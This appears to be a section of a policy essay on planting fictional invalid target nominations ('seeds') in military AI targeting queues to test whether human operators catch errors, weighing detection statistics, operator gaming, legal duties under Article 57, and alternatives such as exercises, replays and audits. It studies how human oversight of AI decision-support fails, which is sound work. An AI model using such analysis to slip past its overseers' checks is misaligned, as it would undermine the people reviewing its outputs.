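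### Whether seeds would reduce reflexive approval

There are good reasons to hope that seeds would make operators check more carefully. In one experiment, people who had seen an automated aid fail checked its later advice more thoroughly. In another, the effects of training on trust faded within hours, but seeds would repeat the experience of seeing the aid fail every week. Operators would also learn of mistakes that might otherwise never be discovered.

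The first difficulty is that seeds have to match real errors, as the probe experiments with letters suggested. The team would have to base its seeds on real mistakes and keep adding new kinds, because the mistakes may change during a war. A former official told Defense One that forces exhaust their prepared list after about two weeks and start demanding new targets. Nominations prepared in a hurry may have different faults from those that analysts compiled over years. Enemies also cause errors on purpose. Defense One describes Chinese forces learning to disguise vehicles so that an opponent's AI misidentifies them.

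Showing operators each kind of defect often enough is a harder problem. If seeds make up 3% of the queue and are split equally among four kinds of defect, an operator sees each kind about once in 130 nominations. The lowest rate that made a noticeable difference in the probe experiments was about one in 20. Reaching that rate for all four kinds would require 12 seeds a shift, or a fifth of the queue.

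If 3% of the queue were seeds and 1% of real nominations were invalid, "approve" would still be the right answer 96% of the time. Volunteers in the doorway experiment shot about a third of the friends when 89% of the figures were enemies, so a few seeds are unlikely to break a habit of pressing the same button. Seeds might still work by making operators expect to be checked, but the laboratory experiments did not test this.

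Operators might also refuse more nominations of both kinds, valid and invalid. Suppose an operator refuses 50% of invalid nominations and 1% of valid ones. If seeds lower his criterion for refusing without helping him tell the two apart, and he now refuses 80% of invalid nominations, the standard formula implies that he will also refuse about 7% of valid ones. Out of 1,000 real nominations, 10 of them invalid, he would stop three more invalid strikes and refuse 58 more valid ones. If only one nomination in 1,000 were invalid, he would refuse nearly 200 additional valid ones for each additional invalid one he caught.

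Extra refusals may be acceptable if each one only sends the file to a second reviewer for ten minutes, but not if one lets a missile crew escape and fire. Israeli personnel in the experiment that Schneier quotes were already reluctant to follow an algorithm's recommendations, so an army with similar staff might have more to lose from extra refusals. Fear of blame could also encourage refusals. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people condemn harmful inaction less than harmful action, which would make refusal the safer choice for an operator worried about his record. Valid twins would help to detect a shift towards refusal, and the programme should count wrong refusals against an operator as well as wrong approvals.

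If seeds made operators read more of the file, operators would catch more invalid nominations, and with fewer wrong refusals than if seeds only lowered their criterion for refusing. Software logs could help distinguish the two effects by showing whether operators opened more pages before deciding.

Some errors are impossible to catch from the file, and seeds cannot train operators to catch them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides monitoring into three requirements: the information has to be available, the overseer has to notice it, and she has to interpret it correctly. A fair seed tests only the second and third. The warning about the school in Minab was reportedly in a separate system, so an operator with a perfect score on seeds might still have approved that strike.

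The software may also shape the decision before the operator opens the file. War on the Rocks (2026) warns that AI can narrow a commander's options before he knows that anyone has made a choice. If the software never presents a less harmful way to achieve the same aim, no seed will reveal the omission. Modern War Institute rejects the idea that a person under extreme time pressure, with no more information than the system has, can reliably overrule its individual decisions, and recommends watching for patterns that suggest the whole system is failing.

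This criticism applies to any approval queue, with or without seeds, and seeds could help show where it is right. If the three experienced reviewers cannot find a defect with plenty of time, the file is inadequate. The team could take 50 past mistakes, reconstruct the files as they stood at the time, and count how many mistakes the reviewers could have caught. If they could have caught only ten, improving the files would do more good than testing the operators.

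### How operators might react

Operators who know about the programme will probably look for seeds. This is harmless if they can find a seed only by noticing what makes it invalid, because the same search will turn up real errors. But if seeds have a distinctive font or an analyst's name that never appears elsewhere, operators can find them without looking for errors. At the European airport, visible flaws in the projected threats raised screeners' scores only slightly, but text files can contain more clues of this kind. The team would need to keep checking seeds for such clues and discard any seed that operators recognised from them.

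A more serious worry is that an operator might treat a real strike as a test. His suspicion would be reasonable, since an invalid nomination is more likely to be a seed than real. If he refuses it, no harm is done, because refusal is correct in both cases. But he might approve a doubtful nomination, assuming the software will stop it if it is fictional. Counting every approved seed as a failure would remove any advantage in doing so. Training could also point out that 97% of the nominations are real, including most of those that look merely doubtful. Neither measure would fully make the operator take a decision that might be pretend as seriously as one he knows is real.

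People who follow up refusals could make the same mistake. If an operator refuses a real nomination because the building is a school, somebody has to correct the database, or the school may reappear in the queue the next week. Staff who assumed the refusal was "probably another test" might not bother. The system should therefore send every refusal of a real nomination to a named person as a task to complete.

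Seeds also take up operators' time. An operator who reviews 60 nominations in an eight-hour shift has eight minutes for each, so 1.8 seeds take about 14 minutes and 12 seeds take 96. To review the same number of real nominations, a force would need about 3% more staff at the lower density and 25% more at the higher density. Without more staff, operators would have less time for each real file, and the seeds could cause the hasty approvals they were meant to prevent.

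Inserting test files could damage operators' trust. Hunter and colleagues warn that drills might make people anxious about being tricked at any moment, or lead them to use other AI tools that nobody monitors. Operators who know that their headquarters plants false files might also start to doubt genuine intelligence, including urgent warnings. The best protection is to tell operators about the programme in advance, discuss the results with them afterwards and use the scores only for training at first. The radiologists who missed inserted cancers had all agreed to take part in the study.

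Some operators might welcome the feedback. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), 12 people with grading experience checked exam marks that an AI system had given. Many felt frustrated, bored or useless, and most began by regrading every answer themselves. Faas and colleagues suggest showing overseers how many errors they have caught. Seeds could provide such a count in weapon approval, where real errors may never come to light.

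A missed seed could also distress the operator. If he learned that he had approved an attack on a fictional school, he would know that the same mistake with a real school could have killed children. Hunter and colleagues recommend telling military participants where to find mental health support, and a live programme would need to do at least that.

Blame is probably the strongest objection that operators could raise. Gaube and colleagues point out that organisations can make individual overseers scapegoats for failures, and that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI output quickly. An army could give an operator 90 seconds for a file that takes ten minutes to read, record that he missed half of the seeds, and use that score after a disaster as proof that he was careless.

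But seeds could also protect operators from being made scapegoats. Suppose the commander randomly assigned some shifts 40 nominations and others 80, and the same people refused 80% of seeds on the lighter shifts and 50% on the heavier ones. That would be good evidence that the heavier workload caused the drop. For this to work, the force would have to keep each score together with the time allowed and the contents of the file, and let operators see and use the records, which an army that wanted a scapegoat would be unlikely to do.

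### Protected sites and the duty to verify

Seeding would put fictional attacks on schools and hospitals into a system built to carry out real ones, and the danger could last long after the approval decision. A seed might describe a school as a barracks, and a copy could end up in a backup or a target database, where an analyst might find it years later without knowing where it came from. An outdated military label reportedly led to the attack on the school in Minab, and seeding would deliberately create similarly false labels.

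Invented places would reduce this danger. The operator's screen could show normal-looking coordinates while the stored record contained none that a weapon could use, and the software could delete each seed after a fixed time. But a careful operator who looked up the building on another map would find an empty field and discover the test. Seeds whose defects appear only in outside sources would therefore have to use real schools and hospitals. Such seeds do not seem valuable enough in a live queue to justify the risk, and would be better kept for a training system with no connection to weapons.

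The main legal question is how seeding relates to Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of civilians in war. The article requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military and is not specially protected. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Many states take "feasible" to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances, including military circumstances. The United States has not ratified the treaty, but its military manual requires feasible precautions.

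Article 57 doesn't mention testing the people who verify targets, and a low score would not prove that any particular attack was unlawful. Other people may have verified the target before the operator saw it, and the duty concerns what was feasible for that attack, not the operator's average. But if an operator approved half of the invalid nominations, a force that relies on his approval as its main check would find it hard to call that check adequate.

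A lawyer could also object that seeding interferes with verification, because it takes time from real files and introduces false information. This would be a strong argument against a programme that filled a fifth of the queue with seeds and added no staff. It is weaker against one that takes 14 minutes a shift, provided trials show that seeding leads operators to catch more errors.

Forces may have another reason to avoid measuring. A commander who has seen that his operators refuse only half of the invalid nominations can no longer say he believed the check worked, and if he changed nothing, the scores could become evidence against him. Commanders therefore have a reason not to create records that victims would want, so a legislature or defence ministry might have to require the programme.

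A perfect score on the inserted test items would not resolve a large part of the legal and moral debate. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) published an essay arguing that decision-support systems also affect war by increasing the scale and speed at which forces can find and attack lawful targets. An operator could refuse every invalid nomination and still approve a thousand lawful strikes that together killed many civilians.

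### Exercises, replays and audits

Three alternatives avoid most of these dangers because none of them puts a fictional nomination into a live queue.

| Method | Can it cause a real strike? | Does it show how operators behave in real work? | Can it find errors that are not in the file? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live seeding | Yes, if the barriers fail | Yes, as long as the disguise holds | No, without using real protected sites |
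| Seeding in exercises | No, if the system has no link to weapons | Only partly | Yes, if the exercise includes outside sources |
| Replay of past cases | No, on the same condition | Only partly | Yes, if the records survive |
| Audit of real approvals | No | Yes | Yes |

In an exercise, the team could use real schools, remove the time limit or fill a fifth of the queue with seeds. Armed forces already run suitable events. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes one near Las Vegas in which seven teams built software to help operators choose a weapon for a target. Organisers of such events could add targets that nobody should attack. The Australian Army Research Centre describes experiments that recorded participants' decisions about lethal force in realistic simulations instead of surveying them. The researchers found that people may not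 always give weight to what a decision-support system shows them.

Participants in an exercise know that nobody will die, and they may be more alert because they expect tricks. Hunter and colleagues suggest making drills long enough to imitate a real watch. An exercise of a few hours with an error in every tenth file would provide little evidence of how people handle the fiftieth routine approval of a real shift.

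However, an exercise is the best place to find out whether seeds work. Researchers could give officers simulated shifts of 60 nominations, 1% of them invalid, and add seeds to half of the shifts at random. They would then compare the share of the original invalid nominations that officers refused in shifts with and without seeds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 75%, they would need about 150 of these nominations in each condition. Fifty officers could provide that if each worked five shifts with seeds and five without. The calculation ignores differences between officers and any effect of the seeds that carries over to later shifts, so a careful study would need somewhat more.

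In a replay, operators review old nominations without knowing what happened afterwards. Some of these later turned out to be invalid, so nobody has to invent a defect or argue about whether it is realistic. The mammography study similarly included cancers that radiologists had overlooked a year or two earlier. But the mistakes that come to light may not be typical, and operators will recognise the famous ones. The force also has to restore exactly what the first operator could have seen, including what other databases contained that day. Small Wars Journal recommends logs that nobody can alter, so that after an accident investigators can reconstruct what went into the software. The same logs would make replays possible.

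In an audit, reviewers with more time and better information check a random sample of real approvals and record which should have been refused. Of the four methods, only an audit finds real errors in current work, including ones that nobody thought of or that the file did not show. An audit done before the strike can also prevent some of them.

The weakness of an audit is the number of files it needs. If 1% of real nominations are invalid and operators catch 80% of those, about one approval in 500 is wrong. Reviewers would have to check about 1,500 approvals for a 95% chance of finding at least one error. One operator takes 26 shifts to produce that many, so an audit can hardly measure individuals. If reviewers checked 1,000 approvals and found nothing wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as three wrongful strikes per 1,000 approvals.

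Audits and seeds can therefore support each other. An audit across a whole command would show which mistakes get through, and the team could copy those mistakes into seeds for exercises. Without an audit, the team would have to guess what operators miss, and might train operators to catch errors that rarely occur.
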